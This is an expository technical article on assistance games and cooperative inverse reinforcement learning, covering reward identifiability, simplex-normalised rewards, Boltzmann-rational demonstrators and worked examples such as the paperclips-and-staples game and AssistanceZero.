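# Reward identifiability and the unit-simplex reward in assistance games

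## Assistance games, reward parameters and the unit simplex

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. Both share a reward function, which only the person knows. This function is a rule that gives each situation a number according to how good it is for the person. The machine has to help while it is still learning, from what the person does, what would count as help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model under that name. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses both names for the same framework, as most current work does.

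Reward identifiability concerns how much a machine can infer about a person's reward from watching them. Two people with different rewards may act alike in every situation the machine observes, in which case it cannot tell which of them it is helping. Several formal results describe the unknown reward as a point on the unit simplex, meaning a list of non-negative numbers, one per state of the world, that add up to one. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, search for the reward on this simplex. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) starts from a uniform distribution over a shifted and rescaled simplex and derives a bound from it. Restricting rewards to the simplex loses nothing as long as only optimal choices matter, but the restriction matters a good deal more when the person makes mistakes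 or when a theorem measures information in bits.

### States, policies and value

The models all build on the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as which room a robot is in and which doors are open. An action is something an agent can do in a state. For each state and action, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

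Reward arrives at every step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ to the power t. Kleine Büning and colleagues offer a second reading, in which the task simply ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The value of a policy is the discounted total it can expect to collect:

V = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

In an example with three rooms, the rewards are 5, 2 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in the first room forever has a value of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, and staying in the second has a value of 20. Someone who starts in the second room and walks to the first collects 2 now and 0.9 × 50 = 45 afterwards, for a total of 47, so walking is better than staying. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

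Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward given the behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe the basic problem as finding the reward that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. A policy is optimal when no action in any state is better than the one the policy chooses, and each such comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. In the three rooms, if the person walks from the second room to the first and stays there, when they could have stayed in the second, we can infer that r₁ ≥ r₂ but not how far apart the two rewards are. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every such inequality, whatever the person does.

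Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to using inverse reinforcement learning to align a machine with a person. The first is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee, and adopts the owner's reward as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward rather than copy it. The second, deeper objection is that the method assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching, whereas someone who wants help has reason to demonstrate and explain, even when this is less efficient.

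### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that depends on both actions, a discount factor, a set of possible reward parameters Θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the machine's action a_R and the parameter θ. The first state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward.

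A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected value averaged over the possible θ. Because both players receive the same payoff, the human gains by teaching and the machine by learning, although the reward includes neither aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine can discard the rest of the history.

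Later versions change the order of play. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step and the machine responds. Kleine Büning and colleagues have the machine commit to a policy for a whole episode before the human responds, so it effectively chooses the environment in which it observes the human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let θ change from round to round, so evidence about an earlier preference may be of little use later.

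### Three ways to write the reward parameter

θ stands for whatever fixes the reward. For Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, it can be any information that encodes the shared goal; their example for a programming assistant is a set of tests that the finished code should pass. Three forms cover nearly all of the formal work.

The simplest reward parameter is a label from a finite list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use two labels, each naming a shape the human wants to build from blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues count about ten labels or fewer in most earlier games, while their own game, set in a Minecraft-like world, has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible target structures. Labels can't be averaged or rescaled, so a preference halfway between two of them exists only if the list includes it.

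A second form gives weights to features. If φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on measure properties of a state, the reward is θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …, and θ is the list of weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as did Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in their navigation experiment, which had three or ten features and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Those weights can be negative and have no fixed sum, so they do not lie on a simplex. A smaller example in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper does use a simplex. The human values paperclips at θ and staples at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, so the two values are non-negative and sum to one, though they apply to products instead of states.

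The third form gives every state its own number. Amin and Singh, and Kleine Büning and colleagues, write the reward as a list r = (r₁, …, rₙ) for n states. This can express any reward that depends on the state alone, but it has as many unknowns as there are states. One maze in Kleine Büning and colleagues' experiments has 392 states (49 cells times eight combinations of uncollected prizes), so there are 392 numbers to infer, even though three prizes determine all of them.

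### Bringing a reward onto the simplex

The unit simplex for n states is the set of lists of n non-negative numbers that sum to one. For three states it is a triangle. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each represents a reward under which only one state is worth anything. Along an edge, one of the three numbers is zero. At the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), all states are equally good, so the person has no reason to prefer one policy to another. With four states the triangle becomes a solid tetrahedron.

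Subtracting a reward's smallest entry from every entry, then dividing the results by their sum, moves the reward onto the simplex. The smallest entry of (5, 2, 0) is already 0 and its entries sum to 7, so it becomes (0.714, 0.286, 0), a point on the edge between the first two corners and closer to the first. Subtracting −3 from every entry of (2, −1, −3) gives (5, 2, 0), so that reward maps to the same point.

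Neither step changes which policies are optimal, because each changes the value of every policy in the same way. Dividing every reward by 7 divides the value of every policy by 7, so the values of the two stay-at-home policies fall from 50 and 20 to 7.14 and 2.86. Subtracting a constant c from the reward in every state lowers the value of every policy by c / (1 − γ). Amin and Singh proved that the optimal policies are preserved in every environment that can be built on the same states, and compared the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. A reward's affine class is the set of all rewards obtained by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

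The argument about the constant holds only if every policy collects the constant for the same length of time. If the person can end the task early, a bonus of 1 per step gives them a reason to continue, and optimal behaviour may change. The condition holds in discounted problems without terminal states. For these problems, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, a wider family of changes to the reward that leave optimal policies unchanged.

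Amin and Singh instead normalise a reward by subtracting the smallest entry and dividing by the range, so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Their method turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), whereas the simplex recipe gives (0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Under their method, two rewards are equivalent if and only if they have the same normal form. Requiring only that a reward lie on the simplex is weaker, because the simplex contains a segment of points in the affine class of (5, 2, 0), including (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

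### A reward on the simplex and a belief about rewards

A probability distribution also consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the literature uses the same symbol, Δ, for both. The reward (0.714, 0.286, 0) describes someone who values the first room at 0.714 and the second at 0.286. These values are certain, and they are not the probabilities that the person wants each room.

A machine that knows the reward is (0.714, 0.286, 0) has the same average reward as one that is 71.4 per cent sure the reward is (1, 0, 0) and otherwise expects (0, 1, 0). If neither can learn more before acting, both should behave the same way, because expected value depends only on the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a machine that works alone after its training has ended. If the machines can ask a question first, an answer raises the uncertain machine's expected reward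 per step from 0.714 to 1, since it can then go to whichever room is right, but adds nothing for the machine that already knows the reward.

A prior on the simplex is therefore a distribution over points that look like distributions. For three states, the uniform prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which spreads probability evenly over the triangle. Its mean is the centre, the reward of a person who does not care which room they are in. A reward drawn from this prior will almost never be exactly at the centre.

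### Identifiability and the Boltzmann-rational human

A feature of the reward is identifiable if unlimited observations of the available kind would determine it. Suppose that a person repeatedly picks one of the three rooms, that no pick affects another, and that the person always picks the best room. Someone with reward (5, 2, 0) picks the first room every time, as does someone with (5, 4, 0) or (1, 0, 0). Even a million picks would therefore identify only which room is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state more generally that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

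Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose. A machine that only needs an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. Amin and Singh make a similar allowance when they define success. The algorithm only has to find some member of the right class, and it has no requirement to meet if the true reward is constant, since a person with a constant reward may do anything.

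Mistakes help identify the human's reward. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the inverse temperature β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking a best action approaches 1. For a single choice among the three rooms, value is just reward, and the choice probabilities are as follows.

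| Reward | β | First room | Second room | Third room | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0) | 1 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.33 bits |
| (0.714, 0.286, 0) | 1 | 46.7% | 30.4% | 22.9% | 1.52 bits |
| (0.714, 0.286, 0) | 7 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.33 bits |

Moving the reward onto the simplex makes a reliable chooser erratic, although the best room is the same. β must increase sevenfold to restore the old behaviour. Normalisation is therefore harmless for an optimal human, but for a Boltzmann-rational one only if β changes along with the reward.

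The frequencies of the worse choices are also evidence. An observer who knows that β is 1 can calculate the gap between the first two rewards as ln(46.7 / 30.4) = 0.429. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices of this kind depend only on differences between actions, so the gaps are identifiable here but an added constant is not. Requiring the rewards to sum to one fixes that constant and leaves (0.714, 0.286, 0) as the only possible reward. If β is unknown, the shares no longer determine a single reward, because (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is also on the simplex, produces the same shares to the last decimal when β = 1.43.

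### Entropy and mutual information

The last column of the table gives the entropy of the person's choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. With k options, entropy is at most log k, reached when all are equally likely. For the 10⁴⁰⁰ structures of Laidlaw and colleagues, the maximum is about 1,329 bits, but their goals come from a dataset of houses and are far from equally likely.

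Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and chooses between two actions, taking the one that fits the goal nine times in ten. The machine's uncertainty about the goal is 1 bit before it observes the action and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the mutual information between goal and action is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the person never made a mistake and 0 if they acted at random. Mutual information is also the average logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the action given the goal divided by its probability when the goal is unknown. Here that average is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5), again 0.53 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applies the ratio form to the human's current action and a later state, to express how much the human influences the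 future.

The data processing inequality, a general fact about mutual information that recurs in proofs, states that if a first quantity is connected with a third only through a second, the third cannot carry more information about the first than the second does. Suppose that the machine sees the person's action through a camera that misreports it one time in ten. The camera's report then matches the goal only 82 per cent of the time, and its mutual information with the goal is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 for the action itself. No further processing of the report can recover the difference. If the machine can also overhear the person talking about the goal, the inequality does not apply, and the action no longer limits what the machine may learn.

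### Two questions for every model

Depending on the model, a machine that infers a reward from unlimited observation could identify the reward itself, only its affine class, or at most the best choice. Many of these models also come with a theorem that gives an upper or lower bound on some quantity. A bound is tight if the true value comes close to it in at least some of the cases it covers, and a correct bound that isn't tight may give little information about the quantity.

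In the three-room example, a single pick carries at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits about the reward. With rewards on the simplex and β = 1, this bound is nearly nine times the true maximum of 0.18 bits, which is attained by a prior that puts a third of its weight on each corner. Even a person whose reward is (1, 0, 0) picks the first room only 58 per cent of the time, so most of the variation in the picks is noise. Multiplying every reward by 7 while keeping β fixed changes no optimal choice, but it raises the attainable maximum to 1.56 bits, close to the bound of 1.585.

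## The original cooperative game, and games where the preference is one of a list

In the three-room example, the person picked a room and the machine only watched. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, the person can choose an action partly for what it teaches the machine. Their smallest worked example is about making paperclips and staples. The reward lies on a simplex with two coordinates, and we can calculate everything in the example by hand.

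### The definition, and one planner for two players

Written as a tuple, an assistance game is

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, A_H and A_R are the human's and the machine's sets of actions (R stands for "robot"), T is the transition function, and P₀ is the joint distribution of the initial state and θ. θ stays fixed for the whole game. Both players' policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's may also depend on θ.

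Finding the best pair of policies is easier here than in the general problem, where several agents share a payoff but each sees something the others don't. In the general problem, each agent may have to track what the others believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs, and known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Here, θ is the only private information. The human sees everything the machine sees and can work out exactly what the machine believes.

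Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the machine and a decision rule for the human, which is a table with one action for each possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for their θ. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent who cannot see the full state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the game there is a POMDP policy with the same value.

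The drawback is that the coordinator must choose among |A_R| × |A_H|^|Θ| options at each step. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a cooking game in which the human wants one of two recipes and each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. This game has 4 × 4² = 64 options, and with ten recipes it would have more than four million. His algorithm avoids listing them by computing the human's best action for each θ from values the solver already has.

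The two players could achieve the optimal pair of policies if they agreed on it before the human saw θ. A real person and a real machine have made no such agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that computing the pair does not solve that problem.

### Paperclips and staples

The human acts once and then the machine acts once. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

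The machine acts last and learns nothing more, so it can treat the average θ under its belief as the true value. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) and 50 of each are worth 50. Staples are the best choice when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

Suppose first that the human ignores the machine and makes whatever is worth most right now. They make two staples if θ < 1/2 and two paperclips if θ > 1/2. They would make one of each only if θ = 1/2, where all three choices are worth the same. A machine that sees two staples infers that θ is uniform between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, and if it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each.

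A human who knows this is really choosing between three totals. They can have 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), or 51 of each, worth 51, or 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each is the best demonstration when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), so θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446, and
51 ≥ 92θ, so θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) works through the case θ = 0.49 in dollars. Two staples are worth $1.02, and one staple and one paperclip are worth $1.00, so the mixed demonstration costs the human two cents. But it raises the value of the machine's output from $45.90 to $50.00, which brings the total to $51.00 instead of $46.92.

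The machine's responses remain best after the human changes strategy. If the human makes two staples, θ now lies between 0 and 41/92, with an average of 0.223, so making 90 staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, the average is now 1/2, so making 50 of each is still best. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and Hadfield-Menell calls this a pedagogic equilibrium.

For preferences between 4/9 (0.4444) and 41/92 (0.4457), the human would like the machine to make 50 of each but still makes two staples, because demonstrating that preference would lose more than it gained.

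### What the demonstration reveals, and what it earns

The human's action follows from θ without any randomness, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the action. Under the uniform prior, the human makes two staples with probability 41/92, one of each with probability 10/92, and two paperclips with probability 41/92:

−2 × (41/92) log₂(41/92) − (10/92) log₂(10/92) ≈ 1.39 bits

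A human who ignores the machine reveals only which half of the range θ is in, which is 1 bit.

The payoffs differ much less. When the human ignores the machine, the total is 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 92 × 3/4 = 69. Teaching changes the total only between the two thresholds. The gain is 51 − 46 = 5 at θ = 1/2 and falls linearly to zero at each threshold, so the average gain is the area of a triangle with height 5 and base 10/92, which is 25/92, or about 0.27. The average payoff with teaching is therefore about 69.27.

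The table adds three other arrangements. In each row the machine responds as well as it can to the human's rule.

| What the human does | Information about θ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | 1.00 bit | 69.00 |
| Makes one of each between 41/92 and 51/92 | 1.39 bits | 69.27 |
| Makes one of each between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.58 bits | 68.11 |
| Uses a reversed code, with one of each between 39/88 and 49/88 | 1.40 bits | 68.28 |
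| Ignores the machine, which is told θ exactly | unlimited | 69.28 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the rule with thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3 to illustrate how the machine updates its belief. This rule reveals log₂ 3 bits, the most that three actions can, but earns less than the rule that reveals a single bit. It leads people with fairly clear preferences, such as θ = 0.35, to ask for a mixed batch that they don't want.

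In the reversed code, someone who prefers paperclips makes two staples, and the machine responds with 90 paperclips. This odd code is stable because the human does best by following it as long as the machine reads the actions this way. It reveals slightly more than the ordinary equilibrium but earns about one unit less. Hadfield-Menell proves the general point with a gridworld containing lava, where two pairs of policies are both mutual best responses but one pair earns more. The payoff therefore depends on which code the machine assumes as well as on how much information the code can carry.

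Telling the machine the exact value of θ would add only 0.006 to the payoff of the best equilibrium. The two-coordinate simplex is a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the machine only needs to know which of three pieces of the segment contains the reward to help optimally. People with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4 give the same demonstration and receive the same 90 staples, and neither would gain if the machine could tell them apart.

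The simplex is a stronger assumption here than it was for rewards attached to states. Multiplying both values by the same positive number still changes nothing, but adding a constant to both can change which option is best, because the machine's three options contain different numbers of items (90, 100 and 90). Someone who values a paperclip at 1.4 and a staple at 1.6 prefers 50 of each, worth 150, to 90 staples, worth 144. Dividing both values by their sum gives θ = 0.467 and keeps that preference. If we first subtracted the smaller value from both, as in the recipe for state rewards, we would get θ = 0 and the machine would make 90 staples.

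### The apprenticeship experiment

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by trying every policy. For larger tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximation and tested it on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The human steers the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot starts again from a random cell and acts alone. Each cell's reward is a weighted sum of features, and each feature is strongest at one location and fades with distance. Both players know the locations, but only the human knows the weights θ.

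The experiment compared two simulated demonstrators. The "expert" collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration, which usually means going straight to the best spot and staying there. The "instructive" demonstrator picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much the match matters. The first term is the reward and the second is a penalty for giving the robot a false impression. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the expert visits one of two areas of high reward and the instructive demonstrator visits both.

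The robot inferred the weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the human as Boltzmann-rational over whole paths. The experiment used either three or ten features, and for each number it tested both demonstrators on the same 500 random draws of θ. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages. Regret is the value the robot loses by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. The divergence compares how likely each path is under the two rewards, and the distance compares the rewards themselves. Lower is better for all three measures.

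| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrator did better on every measure (p < 0.0001). The last two columns are the most relevant here. With ten features, teaching cut the robot's regret by 73 per cent but brought its estimate of the reward only 13 per cent closer to the truth. The robot became much more useful while remaining largely wrong about the reward. Some of the remaining distance may be only a difference in scale, which would add no regret.

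A follow-up varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, using a parameter λ that works like the inverse temperature β. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At λ = 0, the robot treats the demonstration as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it expects a perfect path, and because many different weights share the same perfect path, the human cannot signal which weights are theirs.

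No people took part in the experiments, and the instructive demonstrator knew which learning algorithm the robot was running. The results show how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but not whether ordinary users would teach this way.

### When θ is a label

In the cooking game, θ is the name of a recipe. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A machine that assumes the human is cooking as if alone learns nothing if the human starts with meat, since both recipes need it. In the pedagogic equilibrium, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, so any other first move means the human wants a sandwich. The first action therefore identifies which of the two recipes the human wants, and the pair always finishes in two rounds instead of sometimes needing three.

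With only two labels, the machine can identify θ completely with almost no loss. Laidlaw and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, the game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Two players build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. θ is the finished house. When a player places or breaks a block, both players get +1 if the change brings the grid closer to the goal and −1 if it moves the grid further away.

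No computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so the network in AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' learning algorithm, predicts the block type at each cell separately. Each prediction is a list of ten probabilities, which is a point on a simplex, but it represents a belief rather than a reward. Under the game's reward, an assistant that looked only one step ahead would gain 2p − 1 on average by placing a block that is right with probability p, so it should act once p exceeds one half, however unsure it is about the rest of the house. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require hardly any knowledge of the goal, whereas the final decorations require a lot.

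AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program for games such as Go and chess that searches ahead by simulating moves. That search requires the reward and the next state. In an assistance game, both depend on a θ hidden from the assistant, so the network also predicts the human's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human on houses that were not used in training. Alone, the simulated human completed 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8 per cent, the human needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, made no net contribution to the building. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to leave the blocks alone.

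In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it learned from the correction and broke the others.

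Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of human behaviour and train the best assistant for it, so the human does not plan how to teach, and the result depends on the model. They compared eight such models with recordings of five people building houses. The model trained purely for reward, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational human, predicted people's actions worst. Its cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the real actions were under the model, was 12.2, compared with 2.0 for a model that combined imitation with planning. Five people are a small sample, but the gap is wide, and it matters because many results about inferring rewards assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

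### Learning to help without learning θ

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also use a finite list of N preferences, but let the preference change from round to round. The sequence θ₁, …, θ_T is fixed before play begins. In each round, the human sees θ_t and takes one of M_H actions. The assistant sees that action and then takes one of M_A actions. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the machine in the paperclip game, the assistant observes the reward after every round and can learn from it.

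They measure success by assistance regret. For a number α between 0 and 1, it is

R_T^α = α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(π_H,t, π_A,t; θ_t)

with both sums running over the T rounds. The maximum is over all fixed pairs of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second sum is what the players actually earned. Nothing in the definition refers to the assistant's belief about θ. An assistant that ends with no idea what the human prefers has low regret as long as the pair earned enough.

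The proofs don't need θ to be identified either. A policy for the assistant is a table with one response for each human action, and the human can use it as a menu, picking the entry that is best for their current preference. The value of a menu to someone with preference θ is therefore the highest reward on it. The paperclip game has 3³ = 27 possible menus. The best one contains the totals from before (92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips), and its value averages 69.27 when θ is uniformly distributed. The assistant has to find a good menu, and the human, who knows θ, chooses from it.

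In the first of their two algorithms, the human plans for both players and changes the plan only rarely. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, which finds out by trial which response pays best. Regret then grows at most in proportion to

M_H^(5/4) M_A^(3/4) T^(3/4) log(M_A T) + M_A M_H √T

The second algorithm lets the players agree on a codebook beforehand, so that the human can announce a new plan with a string of actions. The strings in this codebook stand for assistant policies and say nothing directly about θ. This improves the bound to

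M_A M_H √T + M_H √(M_H M_A T) log(M_A T) log T

Both regret bounds hold for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. If the numbers of actions are fixed, neither bound depends on the number of preferences, N, which affects only the running time.

The action counts matter much more. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling M_H multiplies the leading term of the first bound by about 2.4, and doubling M_A multiplies it by about 1.7. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 0.632T, so any bound above that is uninformative. With three actions for each player, as in the paperclip game, and all hidden constants set to 1, the first bound becomes informative only after about 15 billion rounds and the second after about 18 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the second bound's √T growth is the best possible up to logarithms, but they say that the dependence on the action counts may be loose.

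The factor 1 − 1/e comes from the difficulty of the computation. Suppose the preferences are the elements of some large set, each assistant action is a subset, and the reward is 1 if the subset contains today's preference. With k human actions, the assistant's menu holds k subsets, and the best menu covers the most elements. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard. So unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false, no fast algorithm can achieve regret that becomes negligible per round for any larger α.

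In a small game this guarantee is weak. In the paperclip game it is 63.2 per cent of 69.27, or 43.8. A machine that ignored the human and always made 50 of each would do better, averaging 51.5 with the human's own two items included. With only 27 menus, there is no need to approximate. Because the guarantee is a fraction, it also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best pair of policies unchanged but weakens the guarantee by about 0.37c per round, so subtracting the smallest reward first, as the simplex recipe does, gives the strongest guarantee.

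The restriction to preferences fixed in advance is necessary. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a game with N preferences in which the human has only N − 1 actions and the assistant earns a reward only by naming the preference exactly. With hindsight, the players could choose strategies that let the assistant name every preference except the rarest, which succeeds in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. But an opponent who chooses each new preference after seeing the history can always find one that the assistant will name with a probability of at most one half. The players then earn at least (N − 2)/(2N) less per round on average than the best fixed pair of strategies (α = 1), and playing more rounds does not reduce this bound. With four preferences, it is a quarter of the maximum reward.

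## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined about a reward

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, unlike in the cooperative game, the demonstrator isn't trying to teach. Even with unlimited observation, the learner can't tell some rewards apart. Which rewards these are depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions, how many environments the learner sees, and whether the reward can depend on more than the current state.

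### An optimal demonstrator in one environment

In 2000 Ng and Russell gave the exact condition for a policy to be optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh restate, a policy π is optimal for a list of state rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows π, P_a is the same table when they always take action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of π from each state. The factor in front compares the next state under π with the next state after a, so the condition means no single change of action would increase the value.

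Suppose the person in the three-room example can stay or walk to any room, and always goes to the first. With rewards (5, 2, 0) and a discount factor of 0.9, the values from the three rooms are 50, 47 and 45, so going to the first room is worth 3 more than going to the second and 5 more than going to the third. For unknown rewards these differences are r₁ − r₂ and r₁ − r₃, so, as with single picks, we learn only which room is best. On the simplex, the rewards that fit this behaviour make up the third of the triangle nearest the first corner, so under a uniform prior we gain 1.585 bits.

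A constant reward also satisfies the condition, and no further experiment can rule it out, because someone who has no preference may behave just like someone who strongly prefers the first room. Amin and Singh conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise a constant reward would have to misidentify some other rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time. Under that assumption, a person who never enters the second room can't be indifferent between the two rooms. They concede that this may be a strong assumption to make about a demonstrator.

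### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Several kinds of change to the reward leave optimal behaviour as it was. The simplex removes some of them.

| Change | Formula | Effect of requiring a reward on the simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | R′(s) = R(s) + c | Removes it |
| Positive scaling | R′(s) = αR(s), with α > 0 | Limits α but does not fix it |
| Potential shaping | R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Removes it in some environments only |
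| Redistribution over next states | Same average of R(s, a, s′) over s′ | Removes it |
| States never reached | R′(s) arbitrary in those states | Limits R′(s) but does not fix it |

The sum fixes the constant, but the scale stays partly open. The points of the simplex in the affine class of (5, 2, 0) are the mixtures

w × (0.714, 0.286, 0) + (1 − w) × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with 0 < w ≤ 1

The rewards consistent with the observed behaviour form a segment that runs from the edge of the triangle towards its centre. w cannot exceed 1 because no entry can be negative, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero, and for a Boltzmann-rational person a larger β compensates for a smaller w.

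### Potential shaping

Potential shaping uses any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and zero to terminal states. When the person moves from state s to state s′, it adds γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtracts Φ(s). Over a whole path, these terms sum to −Φ(s₀), because the γΦ added on entering a state cancels, after discounting, the Φ subtracted on leaving it one step later. This sum depends only on the starting state s₀, which the person cannot change.

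If the potential is 10 for the first room and 0 for the others, walking from the second room to the first earns 2 + 9 = 11 instead of 2, and each step spent in the first room earns 5 + 9 − 10 = 4 instead of 5. Walking there and staying is still worth 11 + 0.9 × 40 = 47, and staying in the second room is still worth 20. An observer can't tell whether this person only likes being in the first room or also enjoys arriving there.

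A reward on the simplex assigns one number to each state, so it can't represent a pleasure in arriving at a state and excludes that explanation of the behaviour. This exclusion is an assumption, which Skalse and colleagues note may or may not be warranted.

Some shaping is still possible when the reward depends only on the state. The shaped reward must not depend on the action either, so all actions available in a state must lead to the same average potential. If the person can stay in a room or walk next door, both rooms must have the same potential. In the three-room example, this makes Φ constant, and shaping by a constant k only adds (γ − 1)k to every reward.

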